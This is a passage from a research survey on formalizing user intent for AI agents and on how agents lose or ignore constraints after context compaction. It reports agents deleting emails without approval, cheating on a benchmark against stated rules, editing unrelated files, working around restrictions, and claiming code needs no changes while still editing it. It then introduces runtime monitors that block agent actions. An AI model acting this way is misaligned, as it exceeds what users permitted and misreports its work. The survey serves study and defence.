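*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) also concludes that a machine can check a program against a specification, but that there is "no algorithmic way of ensuring" that the specification matches what the user intended, because the intention exists only in informal language.

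The first premise holds for every theorem described so far. CompCert's theorem needs formal definitions of C and assembly, and a trace relation needs someone to define two sets of traces. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second premise with a programmer's request for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Each reading can be specified exactly, but a program proved correct against one is wrong for a user who meant the other.

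One way to challenge the second premise is to make users write in a controlled language, a restricted form of English whose grammar gives every sentence exactly one meaning. A translator for such a language could be proved correct, as a compiler can. Nadeau (2026), in *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, discusses an instruction to page an engineer if a server fails or responds slowly and it is within office hours. If the server goes down at night, one way of grouping the clauses pages the engineer and the other doesn't. A controlled language would settle the grouping by rule, but a user who doesn't know the rule can still write the sentence and intend the other grouping. The mismatch is then between what the user wants and the sentence they write. Formal methods cause a similar shift, which Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* calls "specification inversion". They move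 the burden of precision onto the specification, which can be harder to write than the program.

Controlled language is more useful for showing people an existing specification than for turning their words into one. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that turns written policies into logic, shows its rules to non-experts in fixed templates such as "if … then …". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* explains that templates avoid the errors a language model might introduce when paraphrasing a rule.

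The second premise looks weakest in narrow domains where words have settled meanings, such as network protocols. Engineers write protocol standards so that independently built programs can communicate, which leaves little room for two readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, in which language models turn these standards into specifications in a special-purpose language. A verified tool then generates parsers, the code that reads incoming data, and has done so for 20 standard formats. But the proof still starts from the specification, and only tests and repeated corrections support the claim that the specification matches the standard.

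Ordinary business rules leave more room for interpretation, even when they consist mostly of arithmetic. An and colleagues use the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% if they pay partly with credits, and any discount incurs a $10 processing fee. Credits are sold in fives at 60 cents each. Each counts as a dollar, and they can cover up to half the price. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". Under the service's formal rules, a senior with $35.40 can get in by using 15 credits and paying $35.34 in total. Here the tax is on what the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the admission price instead, the cheapest option costs $35.75, which the senior can't afford. Only the park can say which rule it meant, although the service can reason correctly from either.

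A statistical guarantee avoids the argument because it doesn't claim to be a proof. A translator with a 1% error rate would get 300 independent requests right only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A translator that makes no mistakes on 300 requests therefore probably has an error rate below 1%. This is often the best guarantee available, but it can't establish that any particular request was translated correctly, and it applies only to requests like the ones tested. Someone also has to judge all 300 results. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) shows that the usual shortcut of comparing each result with one annotator's rules understates quality, because different rules can express the same sentence. The researchers instead marked the results for 714 sentences by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one.

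### The user as judge

Another reply is that the request does have an exact meaning, which is the set of behaviours the user would accept. Lahiri agrees that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". But nobody can write this set down, so a proof cannot use it, and one can only sample it by asking the user about particular cases. If a specification covers just ten cases, the user can judge them all, and the only remaining risk is that some of the answers are wrong, but most specifications cover far too many cases for that.

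So it matters how much the specification covers and which cases the user judges. Lahiri arranges specifications on a spectrum from single examples to complete descriptions. The table's inbox examples show what each level could look like.

| Level | Inbox example | How one checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | If the user approves only message 12, the agent deletes 12 and keeps 13 | Run the program on the example |
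| Code contracts | Just before each deletion, the program confirms that the user approved the message | Check the condition during every run |
| Logical contracts | In every possible run, approval comes before deletion | Prove it |
| Domain-specific languages | A complete description of the clean-up in a language made for mailbox tasks | Generate the code with a verified tool |

Examples can also test a specification before any program exists. Lahiri's 2024 paper defines two measures. Let T be a set of examples (i, o), each pairing an input with a correct output, and let S(i, o) mean that the specification accepts output o for input i. The specification is sound with respect to T if

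S(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T.

To measure completeness, one replaces the correct outputs with altered ones and calculates

completeness = altered outputs that S rejects / all altered outputs.

A specification that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of 0. The specification "never delete anything" forbids deleting even an approved message, so it is unsound for any example that includes such a deletion.

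These measures can find errors that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it did not require the result to contain all the common elements. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepted [4] and [5] as well as the correct result, [4, 5], and it scored 0.6. It would also accept an empty list. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in one line fixes the error.

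Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Two other specifications labeled "strong" were also too weak. In three tasks the examples were wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. Soundness and completeness therefore depend on the quality of the examples as well as their number.

Even a partial specification can be useful. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, write postconditions for functions in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the faulty and repaired code. The models worked from the code comments and, in some runs, the faulty function as well. One text-wrapping function produced lines that were too long. Its documentation stated the maximum width, and GPT-4 turned that sentence into a check that caught the bug.

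Across both models and both kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. The best combination of model and prompt caught 47. A bug counted as caught if at least one of ten postconditions passed all the tests on the repaired code and failed on the faulty code, but a developer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired code to compare against. Even in the best setup, only 39% of postconditions were correct for the repaired function, and many of the others would have raised false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but the developer would still have to work out whether the code or the postcondition was wrong.

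### Asking where the candidates disagree

A user will answer only a few questions, so each answer should settle as much as possible. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, a tool that chooses its questions with this in mind. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass a test and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

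min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|).

The score is 1 if the test splits the programs evenly and 0 if they all agree. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether a correct program should pass it. It then discards the programs that contradict the answer. If the split is even, TiCoder discards half the programs whichever answer the user gives.

For a function that finds the common elements of two lists, a test might require that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. A user who rejects this test decides that the result should not repeat elements, a question they probably hadn't considered before.

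Fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, tried to identify which of five candidate programs was correct, if any. They were right 40% of the time when they saw only the candidates, and 84% of the time when they first judged whether two tests should pass. When they were instead given the test inputs and asked to supply the correct outputs, they were right about the programs 64% of the time, too small an improvement on 40% to be statistically significant in a study of this size.

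The study also shows that users can give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. But half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. For those users, TiCoder discarded every correct program, because it treats the user's answers as true. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure. The participants also had a clear description of what each program should do, whereas someone clearing out an inbox may not decide what they want until they see the question.

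*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which participants reviewed changes to rules about who may access what. Precise summaries in plain language raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

### Assumptions nobody stated

A request leaves many decisions open, and a language model usually makes them without telling the user. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls an assumption implicit if the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to noticeably different behaviour. In one example, a user asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The seven-line program returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair exists, though the prompt asked for neither. Wu's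 180 programming tasks contain 676 such assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task.

A tool can ask the user about these decisions beforehand, or report them afterwards for the user to confirm or change. Wu prefers reporting because a report lists what the model actually decided, whereas a question asked beforehand is about something that might not matter. If the user changes an assumption, AssumptionMiner rewrites only the code that depends on it. An agent has to report its decisions before it acts, because finding out that it took "old" to mean six months doesn't help the user much once the messages are gone.

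The reports are also incomplete. The best open models scored 0.816 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious assumptions. The score fell to 0.66 when a description also had to identify the same decision as the reference.

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often programs violate unstated requirements when nobody reviews the assumptions. They removed requirements from 49 short programming problems and kept them as hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1's passed 92.7% of the time. Among the programs that passed, an average of 54.5% per problem for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 violated a hidden requirement.

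These rates are a poor guide to everyday requests, because one person decided what each imaginary developer intended and how much to remove from each request. In one problem, the visible request was to swap upper and lower case, and the hidden requirement was to reverse any text without letters, which no model could be expected to guess.

Each model wrote five programs per problem, and in over 90% of problems either all the passing programs violated a hidden requirement or none did. This is a problem for a tool like TiCoder, because if every candidate program rests on the same wrong assumption, a test that would expose it scores 0 and the user is never asked about it. Generating more candidates from the same model would probably not help much. A list of the model's assumptions could reveal the problem, provided the model can identify the wrong one as an assumption it made.

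### From written policies to rules

A written policy is usually a better starting point than a one-line request because somebody has already thought about the exceptions. People can also review its translation into a specification once and then reuse it.

Amazon's service first turns a policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. To check a chatbot's answer, the service has three language models separately translate it into the same logic, and by default uses a translation only if all three agree. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". More detailed figures from An and colleagues at the same company are less favourable. In their test, the service made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly. This means that 5.6% of its approvals were wrong,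 and it approved only 14.9% of the answers that were actually valid. They report 99.4% soundness because wrong approvals made up only 0.6% of all decisions, but a service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure.

For constraints, refusing too often is safer than approving too often, but an agent that had to wait for this service's approval would rarely act. An approval also covers only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim a right to submit homework late. The service might find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

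Access rules are easier to check because they have a simpler form. Cedar, a language developed at Amazon, permits or forbids a request according to who makes it, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) divides the translation into Cedar into pieces small enough to review. The system first proposes a vocabulary, then a short condition for each requirement. A person or another language model reviews and approves each piece. The system uses the approved pieces to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and a verifier checks it against those limits for every request they cover.

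Suppose a musician shares an album and writes that band members may download the tracks. If the vocabulary has only a role called "band member", the rule admits members of any band. The rule should instead require that the person belong to the band that made this album. Vatsa and colleagues warn that "no later check can tell that the first reading is wrong", so the reviewer has to notice the mistake in the vocabulary. If it is unclear from the document whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. The same question applies to the inbox, because a user who mentions newsletters and adverts may mean only those or may be giving examples.

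AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89%). When the same model wrote policies directly, it matched the reference in 132 (66%). Another test used 316 requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. So 46 of the 48 failures came from the vocabulary, before the model had written any policy.

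*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar for agents. One model writes the rules, conventional software checks their form, and another model judges whether they match the instructions. Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs of agents that handle medical records. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. They take these high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than earlier handwritten ones. This may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing anything. But a rule that forbids all changes would block at least as many runs, so the rates aren't enough to tell whether the translation was faithful.

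Cedar also evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so rules about the order of events are hard to express. Enforcing "ask before deleting" would require another component to record approvals and supply them with each request.

Translating a rule back into English can reveal an error without a reference policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model describe each rule without seeing the original sentence, so that it cannot repeat the wording. The description is then easy to compare with the sentence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula into English, formalize the English again and use a logical tool to compare the two formulas. If the formulas differ, at least one step went wrong. But if the first formalization got the law's meaning wrong and the later steps were accurate,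 the formulas will still match, so somebody has to compare the English translation with the original law.

### Whether prompting is compiling

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "intent compilation" for turning a partly specified purpose into documents that people can inspect and that bind the agent. These documents set out the task, the evidence the agent may use, the permitted methods and who may approve what. "Notify the customer", for instance, is only partly specified because it may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval to send it.

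The comparison is right that intermediate forms are useful, because people can check each one separately. It is also right that the process should be able to stop with an error. In Armesto and Kolb's scheme, an unfilled field stays visible, and the agent has to ask about it instead of guessing.

The comparison with compilers fails because a request, unlike source code, has no standard that defines its meaning. Nadeau points out that compilers apply transformations that preserve meaning, whereas language models propose a plausible continuation of their input. A better model might narrow this difference, but it would not give the request a definition. If a programmer and a compiler developer disagree about a line of C, they can consult the language standard, and where the standard is vague they can agree to make it more precise. A disagreement about a request can only be taken to the user,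 who may not have considered the case. Armesto and Kolb accept that a compiler begins with explicit source code and that intent compilation begins earlier. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

They do propose a useful test, rewording a request without changing its meaning and measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes. If "don't delete anything before I confirm" produces different permissions from "delete nothing until I say so", the translation is unreliable. Even when the permissions match, the model may still be consistently wrong, as the models in DevIntent often were.

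### Two readings of "until I say so"

So far the approval constraint has required the user to approve each message. The request itself doesn't settle this. Suppose the agent suggests deletions in batches and the user replies with a general "go ahead", which the trace records as ok. The constraint then has at least two plausible readings:

- **Batch:** before every delete(m) there is an ok, and suggest(m) came before that ok.
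- **Standing:** before every delete(m) there is an ok.

Under the batch reading, the user's approval covers only messages the agent had already suggested. Under the standing reading, it ends the ban on deletion for good, which is what "until" literally means. Both are safety properties, so a program could be proved to satisfy either one. They differ on the trace

suggest(a), ok, delete(a), suggest(b), delete(b),

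which the standing reading allows and the batch reading forbids. An example that stops after delete(a) cannot separate them, because both readings allow it. If half of the candidate specifications follow each reading, the longer trace gets TiCoder's highest score. In plain language, it becomes this question to the user: "Once you have approved today's list, may the agent delete messages it suggests later without asking again?"

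A user who answers "only if they are newsletters" has given a third reading. Armesto and Kolb call this kind of permission a delegation envelope, in which the user approves a rule in advance instead of each action. The specification then needs an exact definition of a newsletter.

If the agent can't ask which reading the user meant, it can follow the batch reading, because every trace that reading allows also satisfies the standing one. More generally, an agent can do only what every plausible reading allows, though this means interrupting the user more often. It may still violate a reading that nobody listed, such as one that requires the user to approve every message individually.

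The secrecy constraint is harder to handle this way. On the strictest reading, "anyone else" includes the company whose servers run the language model. An agent on those servers then cannot do the task, because it cannot read a message to find out whether it is medical. Before it opens the mailbox, it has to ask, "May the company that runs the model process your medical messages?"

"Nothing from my medical messages" also needs clarifying: "May the agent turn down a meeting because of a medical appointment, if it doesn't give the reason?" If the user says yes, a rule about what each outgoing message contains may be enough. If not, the specification has to compare runs, as noninterference does.

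## How often working agents lose or ignore constraints

Without a specification, "delete nothing until I say so" is only a sentence near the start of a long conversation. It protects the inbox only if it is still in the model's context when the agent is ready to delete and the model then follows it. Several studies from 2026 measure how often one of these conditions fails.

### How compaction works

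One way for the sentence to disappear is compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the procedure that most agents use:

1. After each turn, the application counts the tokens in the conversation and compares the total with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. Once the total reaches the threshold, the application asks a language model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the conversation.
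3. The application discards the conversation and starts a new one. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new conversation fills up, the model summarises that one, including the earlier summary.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, conversations of 100,000 tokens shrank to summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens, and longer conversations hardly produced longer summaries. The prompts for writing these summaries focus on what the agent needs to continue, such as the current state and the next steps. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is why rules go missing, since an agent needs them "only to continue correctly". Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries can't recover it unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

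Summaries can also go wrong in the other direction. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that some had gained instructions nobody had authorised.

### Deletions in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on Yue's case and used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The mailbox held 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, and compaction occurred at 100,000 tokens, before the agent could finish reading. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". A script then sent user messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The delete tool ran without a confirmation step.

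In 20 runs, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each run from its summary five times, with a different phrase each time, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the resulting 100 sessions. The result is usually reported as 0 of 100 sessions before compaction and 30 of 100 after, but both figures come from only 20 separate runs.

Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, although the summarising prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a section for constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the rule, and in two of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

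One summary also changed the goal from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A change like this may explain why the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions when the rule was restated right after compaction, because the rule contradicted the new goal. In one of these sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

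### What survives a summary

To find out how general the problem is, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into old conversations of three kinds: chats, tasks with tools, and long research sessions. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still stated the constraint. A person judged a sample of 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and reached the same verdict on every one.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction, but results varied widely. Two of the eight compaction methods lost nearly every constraint. Neither asks a language model for a summary; one keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words. The three open models that wrote summaries kept about 9% on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, but with the same prompt its rate ranged from 6.7% in chats to 98% in research sessions.

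Retention was lower in longer conversations and for constraints stated earlier. For tasks with tools, it reached about 90% when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the last message. Halving the length raised retention from the first message to 59% and barely changed retention from the last. An approval rule stated in the opening request is therefore the most likely to be lost. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the distance between the constraint and the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end.

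Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to be retained. Introducing it with the words "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Repeating it also helped, but there was little further gain after about 30 repeats. Telling the summariser to preserve every standing constraint worked better. In chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, another open model.

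A constraint inserted into an old conversation is artificial because nothing else in the conversation refers to it. The researchers therefore also collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, which are requests for changes to public software projects, along with records of agents working on them. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

### Rules against cheating

Salle and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks. In one task, ProgramBench, the agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. The request contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the summary had lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the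 tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in most settings and lost more rules each time, so the later averages probably describe mainly the GPT models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost all three rules in 80% of its summaries, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

The agents' task scores showed little sign that the rules had been lost. Moving the compaction threshold anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it couldn't recover these rules that way because they existed only in the conversation. A developer who compares compaction methods by task scores alone could easily choose one that discards the rules.

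The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. Users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary dropped 19% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5%, and the gap between the categories was similar.

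Both constraints in the inbox request are the vulnerable kind, and if the agent loses them, it can't work them out again from the mailbox.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two averages come from different models, conversations and constraints. For the rules against cheating, the table shows the share kept, calculated from the average number lost per summary.

| Constraints | Model that wrote the summaries | Tokens before compaction | Share kept |
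|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted into old conversations | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-E4B | 100,000 | 0% to 36% |
| Inserted into old conversations | GPT-5.4-mini | 220,000 | 7% to 98% |
| From GitHub issues | The same three open models | About 104,000 | 21% to 29% |
| Rules against cheating | GPT-5.3-Codex | 160,000 to 380,000 | 9% |
| Rules against cheating | GPT-5.4 | 160,000 to 380,000 | 41% |
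| Rules against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | 160,000 to 380,000 | 83% |
| From real coding sessions | Models used in Claude Code | Varied | 81% |

The GitHub constraints were real and also mostly disappeared, so the use of artificial constraints can't fully explain the low figure. The mix of constraints explains only a little of the difference from the coding sessions. More than a third of the constraints in those sessions were feature requirements, which summaries rarely drop, but about 74% of the rest were still kept.

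The model that writes the summary probably matters most. With the same programming task and rules, Claude Opus 4.6 kept nine times as large a share of the constraints as GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that the type of conversation also matters. In the coding sessions, users could also state constraints at any point, so some constraints appeared much closer to the compaction than an opening request would.

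Neither average is therefore a good forecast for a particular agent. The studies did not test any GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. Newer models may well write better summaries, but results varied too widely among the tested models to estimate the improvement. Relying on compaction requires testing the specific model and prompt in use.

### When a lost rule leads to a violation

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the consequences of losing a rule. Each of its nine test conversations states a rule, such as a company's ban on emailing outsiders. The conversation then moves to unrelated work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, never broke a rule while the whole conversation was in context. After compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero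 for GLM-5.1.

Chen isolated the cause by giving GLM-5.1 two versions of a summary that differed only in whether they contained the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary included it. GLM-5.1 had done well in the main test because it wrote careful summaries. When it had to act on summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke the rules in 53% of runs.

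Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

In the programming task, the link between losing a rule and breaking it is much weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the cause. The GPT models cheated in 21 runs. They started that early in only one, and in 15 they started after a summary that had dropped the rule in question. But their summaries dropped most rules anyway, so this timing is weak evidence that losing the rule led to the cheating.

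Salle and colleagues therefore compared how agents behaved after summaries that included a given rule and summaries that omitted it. They excluded runs in which the agent had already cheated before any compaction. Agents broke the rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary omitted it and 0.3% where the summary included it. With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance.

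The two studies' results probably differ because their agents had different things to do next. Chen's conversations end with a request for the forbidden action, so only the rule keeps the agent from taking it. A programming agent, by contrast, may never again have a reason to use the internet. Clearing out an inbox is closer to Chen's test, because deleting messages is the obvious next step.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

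If a summary can't be relied on to keep a rule, the application can store the rule elsewhere. In Chen's version, constraint pinning, the application saves the rule's exact text separately and reinserts it after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens per compaction and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The agents still carried out permitted actions rather than refusing everything. In a separate test, three of the models completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the conversation.

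Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well in another of Chen's tests, because compaction didn't change that prompt. The same rules given as ordinary user instructions led to 50 percentage points more violations after compaction. Someone who sets up an agent for a company can use the system prompt, but a user who adds a rule halfway through a conversation usually can't.

Pinning a rule also requires identifying it first. Wang and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do this. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing constraint to a list, which the application attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints, while the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12% on average. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

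The small model could still miss or distort the approval rule. It found 88% of constraints on actions, its lowest rate for any type. It is instructed to skip anything that applies only to the current task, and to consider whether an instruction would still hold if the user asked about something unrelated later. "Delete nothing until I say so" might fail that test, since it concerns only this clean-up. The list also contains one-sentence paraphrases, which may distort a phrase like "until I say so". And the small model only adds entries, so something else has to lift the ban when the user approves a deletion.

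A model can receive a rule from a perfect list and still break it. Restating a rule does much the same thing as listing it, yet 13% of the inbox sessions in which the researchers restated the rule still ended with unapproved deletions. Each of Chen's runs depended on a single decision, whereas an inbox session could last up to 800 turns, which gave the model far more opportunities to break the rule.

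### Fading without compaction

A constraint can also lose much of its effect while the full conversation is still in the context. Wang and colleagues put a constraint in the first user message of a 100,000-token conversation with gpt-oss-120b. The model chose the compliant answer 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% without the constraint. When a short summary replaced the conversation and the constraint came directly after it, the rate was at least 93%.

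In the inbox experiment, however, the same model deleted nothing before compaction. Its earlier turns may have helped, because they showed it making suggestions and waiting.

Yeran Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compares how well models keep following prohibitions and requirements as a conversation gets longer. The model receives eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions, at the second turn of a debugging session and later has to write a long report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials when the report came at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time.

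The title overstates the results. The study covers 12 models but recorded compliance with each rule over time for only four. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. In the same trials, Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell to 53%, but the model obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Not every requirement persisted, either. Qwen 3.5 added a required closing tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 followed almost every rule throughout.

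A more cautious reading is that rules fade when they go against a model's strong habits, such as using bullet points in a report. Gamage mentions another possible reason, which is that each use of a required phrase leaves a reminder in the conversation, while avoiding a bullet point does not. Both explanations could apply to a ban on deleting, though an agent that keeps presenting suggestions and waiting does leave a visible pattern. All eight rules concerned formatting, so the rates are weak evidence of how quickly a ban on an action would fade.

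Constraints can also interfere with the goal. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service repeatedly under a growing set of requirements about its internal structure. At first an agent only had to use a given web framework. Later versions also specified how to divide the code into layers, which database to use and which library to connect it with. The service had to behave identically every time, so the same 291 checks applied to every version.

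For the more capable combinations of agent and model, which included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the simplest version of the task to the most constrained. These checks tested how the service behaved, not whether the agent met the structural requirements. The drop suggests that adding requirements may make an agent worse at the job itself. However, these requirements were technically demanding, and a short rule about approval is much easier to follow.

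### Recognising a problem and carrying on

Some violations happen when the constraint is still available to the agent. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, 137 constraints survived the summary and became relevant again, and the agents violated 26 of them (19%). Most of these violations concerned features or exact values, which an agent can get wrong by mistake. The agents violated only four of the 38 constraints on how to work or what to change.

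Agents also take actions that their tasks do not call for. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents given file-management tasks modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. Tests of the finished task did not reveal these changes. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

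An agent may even describe a problem correctly and then ignore it. Xu and Wu tested this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) with two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. They built 40 small projects, each with an instruction file that prescribed one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might prescribe a simple print command where the code used a logging system. The agents then had to add a feature.

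The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

These agents were obeying an instruction, so the experiment does not show them ignoring one. Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when the two conflicted raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. So the agents could notice the conflict and resolve it sensibly, but they needed to be told which source took priority.

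The inbox agent could face a similar conflict if an old instruction file contains "delete promotions automatically" and the user now says to delete nothing. Here both are instructions, so we can't predict from the experiment which one the agent would follow. Stating which one takes priority is an easy precaution. Checking what the agent does is also sensible, even if it reports the conflict.

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents edit code even when they say they have nothing left to do. A simulated user asked ten times in a row for further improvements to already clean code, without ever naming a problem. The researchers looked for replies in which the agent declined, called the code good enough or asked for a concrete goal, and checked whether it had edited the code in the same turn.

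On 50 short programs, this happened in 36.0% of such replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.3% from Claude Opus 4.8, 16.0% from GPT-5.4 and 4.0% from both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. On ten larger student projects, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 71.7%. A keyword search identified the replies, so some may have referred to only part of the code. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 left the code unchanged soonest, at about the third request on average. When the requests continued, it also did the most further editing, equivalent to rewriting the original code 6.7 times.

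The user kept asking for changes, so the agents broke no constraint by making them. But they acted against their own stated judgment, probably because they gave more weight to the latest request. So in the inbox example, "I'll wait for your approval" is weak evidence that the agent will wait, especially if the user's next message is "keep going".

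## Checking actions just before they happen

An agent that says it will wait before deleting something may still delete it, so a dependable check has to sit outside the model. A runtime monitor inspects each action the agent proposes and can block it. It works the same way regardless of why the model proposed a deletion or whether the user's instruction is still in the context. It needs only an exact rule and a reliable record of the run so far.

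### What watching and halting can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Three facts determine what such a monitor can enforce:

1. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs.
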